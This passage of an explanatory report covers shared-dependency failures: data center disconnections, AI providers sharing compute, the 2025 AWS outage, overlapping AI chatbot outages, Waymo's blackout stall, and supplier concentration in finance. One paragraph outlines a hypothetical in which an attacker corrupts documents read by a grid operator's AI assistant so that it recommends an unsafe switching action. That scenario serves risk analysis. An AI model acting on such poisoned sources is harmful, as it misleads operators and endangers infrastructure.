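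Until they have those settings, planners can use a deliberately pessimistic assumption. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, advises them to assume that a data center disconnects if the voltage stays below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. Every dip in the 2024 event was deeper and longer than that, so this assumption would have predicted the loss of every affected site at the first dip, but some stayed connected throughout. The assumption therefore overstates the danger for some sites, but it gives their operators a reason to disclose what their equipment can do.

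On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for computing loads by December 31. FERC also required NERC to change its rules so that companies responsible for these loads would register with it (National Law Review, *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*, 2026). The proposed standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

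NERC planned to cover connection requirements and the data that planners need in its first standards, and to leave minimum ride-through requirements until 2027. Better data might have helped PJM prepare for the July event, but it would not have kept any data center connected.

The registration rules may also leave out smaller data centers. In August, NERC's draft covered sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, while Savalia described a draft with a threshold of 20 MW. NERC lowered its threshold for inverter-based power plants from 75 to 20 megavolt-amperes because groups of smaller plants had contributed to disturbances. Many small data centers with the same settings could cause a similar problem.

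PJM's own proposal goes further. Starting January 16, 2027, it would require sites of 50 MW or more to ride through disturbances. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) sets out a September draft. A data center could draw less power during a deep voltage dip, but it would have to return to more than 90 percent of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage recovered. It would also have to keep operating normally at frequencies between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, a range far wider than July's frequency change.

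Rules also need to cover repeated dips. Dominion requires large customers to withstand at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which closely matches the 2024 event. AEP, another utility in PJM's area, requires them to withstand at least two voltage disturbances in a row. A data center that disconnects after the third dip could meet AEP's minimum but not Dominion's.

Texas approved its ride-through rules on July 9 and put them into effect on August 1. The rules also require load to return within two seconds after many voltage dips, but the requirement for dips to between 50 and 80 percent of normal voltage does not fully apply until 2028. Sites that were operating or had approval to start by November 14, 2025, are exempt, as are some that had already signed connection agreements.

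PJM would instead give existing sites one year to comply. That may be too little time for sites that need new equipment, but an exemption like Texas's would leave about 10,000 MW of computing load in PJM's area with its present settings. The quick recovery in June 2025 suggests that at least some of these sites could improve without rebuilding their power systems.

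## Shared computing, network and power supply

The data centers that disconnected from Virginia's grid in July 2026 kept running on their own backup power. If a data center itself fails, every service inside it stops unless the service's owner can run it elsewhere. Those services may belong to competing companies, whose customers may not know that the services share a building.

### How rivals come to share a supplier

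Large data centers cost billions of dollars, so a company that builds more than it needs has good reason to rent out the excess, even to a rival. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, makes the competing model Grok. The agreement covers more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia processors. Google also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026).

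Anthropic also has agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, Fluidstack. Having several suppliers protects a service against the loss of one only if the others have spare capacity. Until the SpaceX agreement, Anthropic had been lowering some customers' usage limits at peak hours, which suggests that it had little spare capacity. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its other facilities might not make up for the loss of a large one, according to Newsbeast's Greek news report *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

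An AI provider chooses which data center handles each request and can change that choice from hour to hour. Customers see only a brand and an internet address. Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software from one company and a transcription service from another. The two products might use rival AI models that run in the same data center. The hospital couldn't learn this from its contracts, which name only the two sellers, and the sellers may not know where the models run either.

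Services can also share something as small as an entry in the *domain name system* (DNS), which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. If the entry for a service is missing, new visitors cannot find its computers, even if those computers are working properly. Data centers with different owners may also share a power line.

### How a short outage becomes a long one

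Programs that get no answer usually try again. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If it stops for one minute, 48,000 requests go unanswered. If the programs waited instead of resending them, the service could use its spare capacity to clear the backlog in four minutes.

But suppose each program gives up after ten seconds and sends its request again. When the service returns, it receives about 4,800 repeated requests a second on top of the usual 800. Within about two seconds, the queue contains more than ten seconds' work. From then on, the service runs at full speed, but programs have already abandoned most of the requests it answers, and the number of waiting programs keeps growing.

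Engineers call this *congestive collapse*. It can continue long after the original fault is gone, as when the ten pumps kept reopening the relay on their shared power line. Programs can help prevent it by waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay, so that they don't all retry at the same time. The operator can also *throttle* requests, which means refusing most of them so that the rest finish on time.

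When an AI service fails, its users can overload a working one by moving to it. Suppose three services each run at 70 percent of capacity. If one fails and its users divide evenly between the other two, each would need 105 percent of its capacity. If only half of the failed service's users move, each runs at about 88 percent. People take a while to switch, but software that changes providers automatically can move the load in seconds.

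### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a long outage in its northern Virginia region that began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, and continued into October 20. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to an empty DNS record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

Two kinds of program kept DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. The Planner regularly produced a new plan, listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centers, applied these plans. AWS ran three so that the updates could continue if one failed, but this also allowed two of them to interfere with each other. The plan numbers below are invented, but the steps come from AWS's account:

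1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the one in use and starts applying it to one address after another. Unusual delays slow it down.
2. The Planner produces many more plans. Enactor B picks up plan 120 and quickly applies it to every address.
3. Enactor B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 120.
4. Meanwhile, Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaces plan 120 with plan 100. It relies on its earlier check, which is now out of date.
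5. The clean-up deletes plan 100, although it is now in use, and DynamoDB's main address record becomes empty.

This was a race condition, the same kind of error that froze FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. A second check just before writing would probably have prevented it, as would a rule against deleting a plan in use. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the record at 2:25 a.m.

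The original fault had therefore lasted less than three hours, but most of the disruption was still to come.

| Pacific time, October 20 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore DynamoDB's record |
| 4:14 a.m. | They throttle work and start restarting the programs that manage servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | These programs have regained control of all servers |
| 6:21 a.m. | A backlog of network settings causes new delays |
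| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers stop an automatic system from removing healthy equipment |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new virtual servers normally |

AWS rents out *virtual servers*, which share physical machines. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but AWS's management program could start a new one only on a physical machine for which it held a current "lease". It maintained each lease by checking the machine every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before finishing and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this congestive collapse. It restarted the program to empty the queues and used throttling to keep them short.

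That repair released a backlog onto the next system, which sends network settings to new servers. Some servers failed automatic health checks, even though nothing was wrong with them, because they entered service before their settings arrived. AWS's *load balancers*, which spread traffic across servers, then repeatedly dropped out of service and returned. This sometimes triggered an automatic switch away from a whole group of data centers, which removed working capacity when customers needed it.

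The outage also affected some customers who had chosen other regions. For about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any AWS region, because Redshift checked their credentials through a service in northern Virginia. AWS calls this a defect, and it was also a hidden dependency for customers who had deliberately avoided Virginia.

AWS had moved its customer support site to another region as planned, but many customers still could not use it. The account system sent the site invalid responses, and the site blocked legitimate users. As with the false weather forecast, no response would have done less harm, because the site would then have ignored the account system.

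Outside AWS, the outage interrupted the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure in the same part of the country that also spread to other services.

After the 2025 outage, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to test recovery at scale, limit how much capacity health checks could remove, and adjust throttling to the length of the queue. These three measures would help even if the next outage began with a different fault.

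### Three AI services fail on one morning

On September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had overlapping outages. The times below are Pacific and come mainly from the companies' status pages, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

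| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:00 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing center |
| ChatGPT | About 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error, which OpenAI fixed at about 8:17 |

OpenAI's status page also recorded a second period of errors, which may be why reports give different start times for ChatGPT. Google's Gemini is a doubtful fourth case. Users reported problems, but Google acknowledged only a fault with newly created access keys for developers, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

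No company or investigator has confirmed a common cause for all three outages. The case for a link between Claude and Grok is fairly strong, because they failed within about seven minutes of each other and Anthropic rents computing in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologized to its "compute partners", without naming them. Anthropic did not say whether its infrastructure issue was in Memphis.

Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 does not prove that the two services shared a building. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Grok uses Colossus 2 and 3, which are more than ten miles from Colossus 1. But the agreements also give Anthropic access to Colossus 2, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceXAI did not say which site failed. The outage could have affected one building that both companies used,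 or several buildings that shared a power line or network.

### Coincidence, shared supply or shifted load?

The companies' records could settle most of this. If a *shared supply* failed, Anthropic's logs should show that requests sent to Memphis failed while those sent to Amazon's or Google's machines succeeded, at least at first. The errors should also have begun when SpaceXAI's equipment stopped. Anthropic reported trouble with only some of its models, as one would expect if it had lost part of its capacity, but a faulty software update could have had the same effect.

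*Shifted load* might explain ChatGPT's outage, which began more than an hour after the other two. If so, OpenAI's traffic should have risen well above its usual Thursday-morning level before the errors began, but nobody has published the figures. OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error, which can happen without extra traffic, though a surge can expose a routing mistake that did no harm at lower volumes. The outage tracker Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, but that number mostly reflects how many people use it and were bothered by the outage, and doesn't show whether they had just come from Claude.

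Load shifted from Grok is a poor explanation for Claude's problems, because they were recorded as starting before Grok's. CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, but according to the times it gives, Claude's problems began seven minutes earlier. Status pages can be wrong by a few minutes, so the server logs would be better evidence.

*Coincidence* is harder to judge because it depends on how often these services fail. Suppose each has 20 three-hour outages a year, at random times. All three would overlap about once in 355 years. If outages occur only during some 2,000 working hours a year, when staff release new software and demand is high, they would overlap about once in 18 years. If one fault in Memphis caused both the Claude and Grok outages, only ChatGPT's outage has to be a coincidence. With the same invented figures, the chance that it would overlap with the others is about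 1 percent if outages happen at any hour and 6 percent if they happen only during working hours.

It is therefore reasonable to think that Claude and Grok went down that morning because they shared a supply, and that OpenAI's error was unrelated, but this is still a guess. To confirm that its outage was unrelated, OpenAI would have to show that the routing error would have occurred even if Memphis had kept running. It could do so by publishing the change that caused the error and data on its traffic before the error.

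The coding tool Cursor, which runs on models from several companies, is a much clearer case. It blamed its problems that morning on Grok and Claude. Users knew which companies' models Cursor offered but not what those models depended on, so a user who switched from Claude to Grok as a precaution might have gained nothing.

IBTimes Australia reports suggestions that businesses set their software to give up sooner on a slow AI service and switch automatically to another. This would help one business, but if thousands did it, the shorter waits would produce more retries and the automatic switching would send a sudden surge of requests to the remaining services. Another suggestion was to keep a smaller model on local computers. This seems better for everyone else because it adds no load to other providers, but the smaller model may perform worse.

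IBTimes Australia reported that none of the AI companies published a detailed explanation. But AWS promises to publish a summary after any outage that has broad and significant effects on its customers, and keeps it available for at least five years. Without AWS's summary of the 2025 outage, outsiders would have known that many services failed together, but they probably wouldn't have known that a clean-up program had deleted a plan that was in use.

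### Driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut

Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, after a power cut that at one point affected 130,000 customers. The taxis carry their own batteries, so the power cut did not stop their motors. Traffic lights failed across much of the city, and police had to direct traffic at some intersections.

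Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that its plan is safe. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests had delayed the replies and added to congestion. The crossings show that the cars could handle a dark light, but the count doesn't measure how many cars stopped or for how long.

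Asking staff for help is a sensible rule for a car that can't handle a situation, and a small staff is enough if cars need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars share enough staff to answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day the cars send ten a minute and hardly wait. If dark traffic lights raise this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute at first. Waiting cars send no further requests, so the queue levels off at about 330 cars, a third of the fleet, each stopped in traffic for about eight minutes.

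Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, according to Stanford CIS, a center for the study of law and technology. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately.

Lost communication may have contributed too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that cars could lose contact with remote staff. Waymo's explanation is that requests arrived faster than people could answer them. Hiring more staff would shorten a queue but would not help a car without a signal. Waymo's records of when each car sent a request and when an employee received it could show how much each problem contributed.

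Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo partly agreed. According to IoT Insider, the company said the power cut had exposed limits in procedures it designed early in its deployment. As the blackout continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argued that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

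Waymo then began updating the software in all its cars to give them more information about regional power cuts. If this lets them cross dark intersections with fewer requests, the queue should be much shorter next time. Waymo would also rely more on the same software in every car, so it would need to test the update with many cars and many dark intersections at once.

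## How far AI already runs infrastructure, and from how few suppliers

A shared AI model can make many systems fail together only if many operators depend on it and let it influence something important. Finance is the easiest sector to measure because regulators there survey companies about both conditions. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, their review of AI security, that public evidence is uneven across infrastructure sectors.

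### How much authority AI has

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four ways to divide control between people and AI, and suggest where each is suitable:

| Arrangement | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Set safety limits in advance | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | Steady operation and predicting when equipment needs repair |
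| Human in the loop | Approve high-impact actions beforehand | Restoring service after an outage |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

These are recommendations, and the paper doesn't measure how many operators follow them. One system can also combine several arrangements. Waymo's taxis drive themselves but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm a plan, which is how the queue formed in San Francisco.

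People who schedule power stations consult AI weather forecasts, but a trading program may act on the same forecast without anyone checking it. Drones and other robots inspect transmission towers, pipelines, offshore wind farms and water systems. If a robot misses a crack, the resulting damage is usually slow and confined to one place, so it is unlikely to make several systems fail suddenly together. Cloudflare's bot detector has a more immediate effect, because websites can automatically block visitors based on its scores.

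AI that only advises can still contribute to a failure. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals, incident reports and notes about the network. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it. If several grid companies used the same assistant and the same corrupted source, they could all make the same mistake, even with a person approving each action.

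According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The act allows operators to run these AI systems fully automatically, but developers must design them so that people can oversee them.

### What financial companies let AI do

The Bank of England and another UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published their fourth joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on October 26, 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded to the survey and 105 completed the full version, which included questions about *AI agents*, systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Of those 105 firms, 80 percent had deployed agents and another 14 percent planned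 to do so within a year.

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little supervision at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row. The last row represents about two firms, which suggests that companies are cautious, but systems can fail together without broad autonomy. The relays that spread the 2003 blackout acted within predefined rules, and 46 percent of these firms now let some AI agents act within such rules.

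No more than 9 percent of firms expected to use agents within the next year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. Simpler programs have long bought and sold automatically, so people still don't approve every trade.

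In July and August 2026, Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30 percent used AI agents and 25 percent were testing them, including for some activities related to trading. The reported percentages are all multiples of five, which is consistent with counting just the 20 institutions, so 30 percent may mean six institutions. The Hong Kong and UK samples are so different that the gap between 30 percent in Hong Kong and 80 percent in the UK is weak evidence of which has adopted agents faster.

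The share of surveyed UK financial firms using AI rose from 75 percent in 2024 to 86 percent in 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, so comparing the two figures requires care. The results describe only the firms that took part. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

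### How few suppliers they use

Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the AI systems in the 2026 UK survey. Among systems that firms considered highly material to their business, the share was 53 percent, up from 35 percent in 2024. A few large firms strongly influence these shares. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that ten respondents accounted for 43 percent of all reported AI systems and 62 percent of the highly material ones.

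The following shares belong to the three largest suppliers of each service. The 2024 figures come from FIN, a financial news site.

| Service | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud (cloud and computing in 2026) | 73% | 79% |
| AI models (models reached through an online interface in 2026) | 44% | 54% |

These are shares of reported relationships, so a bank that uses two cloud companies counts twice. The chance that two cloud relationships picked at random are with the same supplier is the sum of the suppliers' squared shares. If the top three divide their 79 percent equally, this is at least 3 × 0.263², or 21 percent, and it is higher if one of them dominates. For models, the minimum is about 10 percent. Sharing a supplier doesn't guarantee a shared outage, because a cloud company runs many data centers and most of its failures do not reach all of them.

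Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* covers 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. Among the financial institutions, 76 percent used OpenAI's models, 57 percent Google's, 35 percent Anthropic's and 15 percent DeepSeek's. The top three cloud companies served more than 80 percent of them, and 46 percent used AWS.

At least 33 percent of these institutions must use both OpenAI and Google, since the two figures add up to 133 percent. A second supplier protects a bank only if it can take over the first one's task, but a bank might use one model to write code and the other to answer customers. Among regulators, 48 percent also used OpenAI's models, and a regulator that used one to check a bank's risk calculations might miss the same errors the bank missed.

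Systems that a company builds itself may also depend on outside suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 63 percent of financial institutions had built internal workflows on external models. If UK firms counted such systems as their own, the UK figure of 39 percent could understate dependence.

Customers often know little about what they buy. Only 24 percent of the UK firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances for the highly material ones, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com. Such assurances can't reveal a dependency that the supplier has overlooked. Lewis Silkin reports that firms considered many of their cloud relationships both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for ending them.

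The Bank for International Settlements' *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* also lists reliance on a few dominant suppliers of AI hardware as a concern. If a chipmaker stops production, the chips already in data centers keep working, whereas a cloud outage disrupts customers' services immediately. But a flaw in the chips' design or a faulty update to their software could affect many data centers at once.

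### What researchers and regulators conclude

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 226 sources, most of them from 2015 to January 2026. They argue that if several infrastructure operators share a model, one compromise at its supplier could reach all of them. They call this "not a wholly new class of dependency risk", but say that reuse of the same models and reliance on a few suppliers increase exposure to it.

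They acknowledge that their evidence is thin. Only 23 of the 226 sources deal with failures spreading between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defense. These counts reflect what researchers have written about and don't measure how often each problem occurs. Much of the review also concerns deliberate attacks, while many of the failures in grids and cloud services began with an ordinary fault.

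Physical failures can happen too fast for operators to respond, as when Italy's last links to its neighbors tripped within seconds in 2003. Thapa and colleagues describe physical failures as spreading over hours, which gives operators time to respond. They therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they consider it a new problem that AI can act faster than people can supervise it. AI is more likely to speed up decisions that people used to make slowly, such as how to schedule power stations or whether to approve a payment.

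The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, judged in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that companies appeared to make limited use of generative AI for critical functions. It also warned that growing use could create critical dependencies, and that some technology companies supply both the models and the computing they run on. A bank with separate contracts for models and computing may therefore depend on one company for both.

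The board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Most respondents collected data on AI adoption, but few collected data on whether AI makes companies trade alike. Regulators could therefore know that most banks use the same model without knowing whether it leads them to sell at the same time.

In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, a senior Bank of England official, said the Bank would test whether herding by AI could amplify sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank and the FCA have also set up a group of outside experts and companies that is studying concentration among model suppliers and AI's move into credit assessment and trading.

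British officials disagree about how quickly to act. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under its rules for critical suppliers before the end of 2026. In November Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that delegating decisions to agents with different aims is an old problem. According to Legal 500, he emphasized accountability and compliance with existing rules and did not call for new ones.

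### How AI could make joint failures less likely

Better forecasts could prevent some of the shortages that start cascades. Suppose ten utilities each typically misjudge the next day's demand by 100 MW, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Their combined error is typically about 608 MW. If together they hold 1,200 MW in reserve and the errors follow a bell curve, they run short about one day in 41. If AI cuts each utility's error by a fifth, they run short about one day in 146, because a small reduction in typical errors makes extreme ones much rarer.

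But if the same AI forecasts also raise the correlation to 0.6, the utilities run short one day in 33, slightly more often than before. AI might not raise the correlation, because some utilities may already have shared a forecast.

AI can also help people find bad data, as GraphCast did when its forecasts exposed an error in ERA5. In the Hong Kong survey, 90 percent of institutions were using or assessing advanced AI models for cyber defense, and they said the models sped up analysis and detected more threats. These are users' impressions rather than test results, but an earlier warning about a faulty data feed could give operators time to stop using it.

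Many infrastructure models can be small and specific to one site. A model that a utility trains on the records of one water tower won't inherit errors from a general model that thousands of companies use. It could still fail in the same heat wave as its neighbors' models, but not because of a common supplier. Thapa and colleagues review only large, general-purpose AI, so their concerns about shared suppliers may not apply to these smaller models.

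Older software often came from a few suppliers too. More than 100 utilities used the GE product whose alarms froze at FirstEnergy in 2003. If a utility replaces such a widely used product with AI, its dependence on a shared supplier may stay the same or even fall. Judging whether AI increases this dependence requires comparing the market shares of AI companies with equivalent figures for the software they replace.

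Fast automatic action can also stop a cascade. If an automatic system in Ohio had recognized the danger in 2003 and disconnected enough customers in time, it could have prevented the wider blackout. Thapa and colleagues warn that several AI protection systems could instead respond to one another and make a disturbance worse.

### More AI, more concentration and less time to intervene

Operators may adopt AI, move to fewer suppliers and let software act faster all at once, but each change has a different effect. A simple extension of the beta-factor model shows how. As before, *p* is each controller's daily failure probability and β is the shared proportion of it. If *c* is the chance that someone corrects the shared fault in time, then

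P(all fail) ≈ *p* × β × (1 − *c*)

The figures below are invented:

| Ten pump controllers | *p* | β | *c* | All fail about once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing software | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4,000 days |
| More reliable AI from separate suppliers | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 8,000 days |
| The same AI reliability from one supplier | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2,000 days |
| One supplier, with less time to intervene | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,100 days |

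In the last two rows, each controller is twice as reliable as the old software, but all ten fail together more often. The order of the changes is illustrative. AI could also raise *c* by alerting staff sooner, and separate suppliers could still have a high β if they trained their models on the same data.

How quickly a system must act depends on the task. A relay has to disconnect a short circuit before a person could read the alarm, but a pump that fills a water tower overnight can usually wait an hour while someone checks a surprising forecast.

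## Finding and reducing hidden dependencies

Operators can prepare for the failure of a shared weather feed only if they know they share it. They can look for hidden dependencies by tracing their suppliers, causing small failures on purpose, or searching their records for systems that fail together. Links that matter only under stress are the hardest to find, so operators also need protections against causes they haven't identified.

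### Tracing suppliers' suppliers

A town can trace its supply chain by asking each vendor where its forecast comes from, then asking that supplier the same question. The town can learn this way that its two vendors resell one center's output. Because this covers only the town's own vendors, someone has to collect the chains from all ten towns and count how often each company appears.

The EU does this for finance under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Financial companies keep a register of their contracts for digital services and send it to regulators at least once a year. A template in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) links the companies in each supply chain and ranks them. According to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*, a lower number means a supplier is closer to the financial company. If two banks have different suppliers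 at rank 1 but the same one at rank 2, regulators can see the overlap even if neither bank can.

Three EU regulators used these registers to choose the first 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. They also considered how important each supplier was and how easily customers could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists cloud, data center, network and financial technology companies among them. Advisera's *Annex* reproduces a DORA template on which critical suppliers map their own subcontractors.

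The registers have gaps. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024) requires supply-chain details only for services that support critical or important functions, and a company may not realize that a cheap data feed is critical until the feed fails. Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026) reports that Malta's regulator found some companies had no formal contract with a supplier. Contracts also contain little about links inside a supplier, such as the one that disrupted some Redshift users in every AWS region when the northern Virginia region failed.

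DORA has so far produced more information than evidence that systems have become more reliable. Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA*, a French trade article, reports that regulators have been auditing the telecom company Orange for a year and that Orange expects no result before February 2027. Orange has reduced about thirty points of concern to nine, mostly by improving its governance, record-keeping and procedures. Financial companies told Alliancy that they struggle to decide which suppliers the law covers. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators may still have limited control over cloud providers.

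EU financial companies reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and about 29 percent of them began with outside suppliers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Many of the reports came from two events, the Iberian blackout and an outage of TARGET, the euro area's settlement system for large payments. The total therefore overstates the number of separate failures, but reports of the same event can show regulators which companies depend on the same system. The French Banking Federation told Alliancy that 30 to 40 percent of the reports were unnecessary. This was the first annual report, so it can't show whether the EU's DORA rules have reduced failures.

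The UK started later but asks suppliers for more detailed dependency maps. The finance ministry, HM Treasury, designated units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical from July 13, 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

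Each designated company has 12 months to map the resources behind its critical services and the links between them, so the first maps are due in July 2027. The Bank of England (2024) suggests including AI models, domain name systems, cooling and energy supply, and wants the maps to identify single points of failure. Such a map is much more detailed than a list of contracts, but engineers can only include the links they know about.

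Both regimes leave gaps around AI, and neither is designed to find out whether, for example, ten water utilities share an AI model. UK oversight covers only services that are critical to the financial system, and Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI companies, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. EU regulators issued a statement on advanced AI models in July 2026, but it placed no new legal duties on their suppliers, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains.

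### Testing by causing failures

A fault test checks whether a system behaves as its engineers expect when part of it fails. They write down what should happen, disconnect one component, watch the result, and reconnect the component if the harm spreads. Netflix made this approach well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when staff are available to fix any problems.

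A town could disconnect its weather feed for an evening to see whether the controller still fills the tower. This would test how the controller handles a missing forecast, but not a false one. To test a false one, engineers would have to give the controller a forecast of 15°C before a hot day, preferably using a copy of the controller that doesn't run a real pump.

Testing one component at a time misses failures that involve several. For example, starting one pump adds 0.4 MW of load to the towns' power line, but the relay opens only when an eighth pump starts. Testing every combination becomes impractical, because 100 components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

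Some dependencies appear only when a failure lasts a long time or affects many systems. Two backup generators can each pass a one-hour test even though both would need diesel from the same depot on the second day of a blackout. Facebook regularly practised losing whole data centers, which helped its staff restart services after a long outage in October 2021. But the backbone network connecting all the data centers failed that day, and Facebook had never practised losing that network.

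Engineers can safely simulate failure conditions, but a simulation includes only the links its builders know about. Full-scale tests can reveal unknown links, at the risk of causing the outage they are meant to prevent. AWS chose to test recovery at larger scale after its 2025 outage, when the hardest problems arose as thousands of servers restarted.

In a sector-wide exercise, staff from many organizations work through an invented emergency together, and they might discover that five companies all plan to hire the same repair crew. NERC runs an exercise called GridEx for the North American power industry every two years. Critical suppliers to UK finance must also take part in scenario exercises, some of them with their customers, according to The Paypers' *UK regulators set new rules to enhance resilience of service providers*.

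Participants in an exercise often describe what their equipment would do instead of running it, so they can repeat a mistaken belief. If FirstEnergy's operators had been asked in an exercise before the 2003 blackout, they would probably have said that an alarm would alert them when a line tripped.

### Searching records for shared failures

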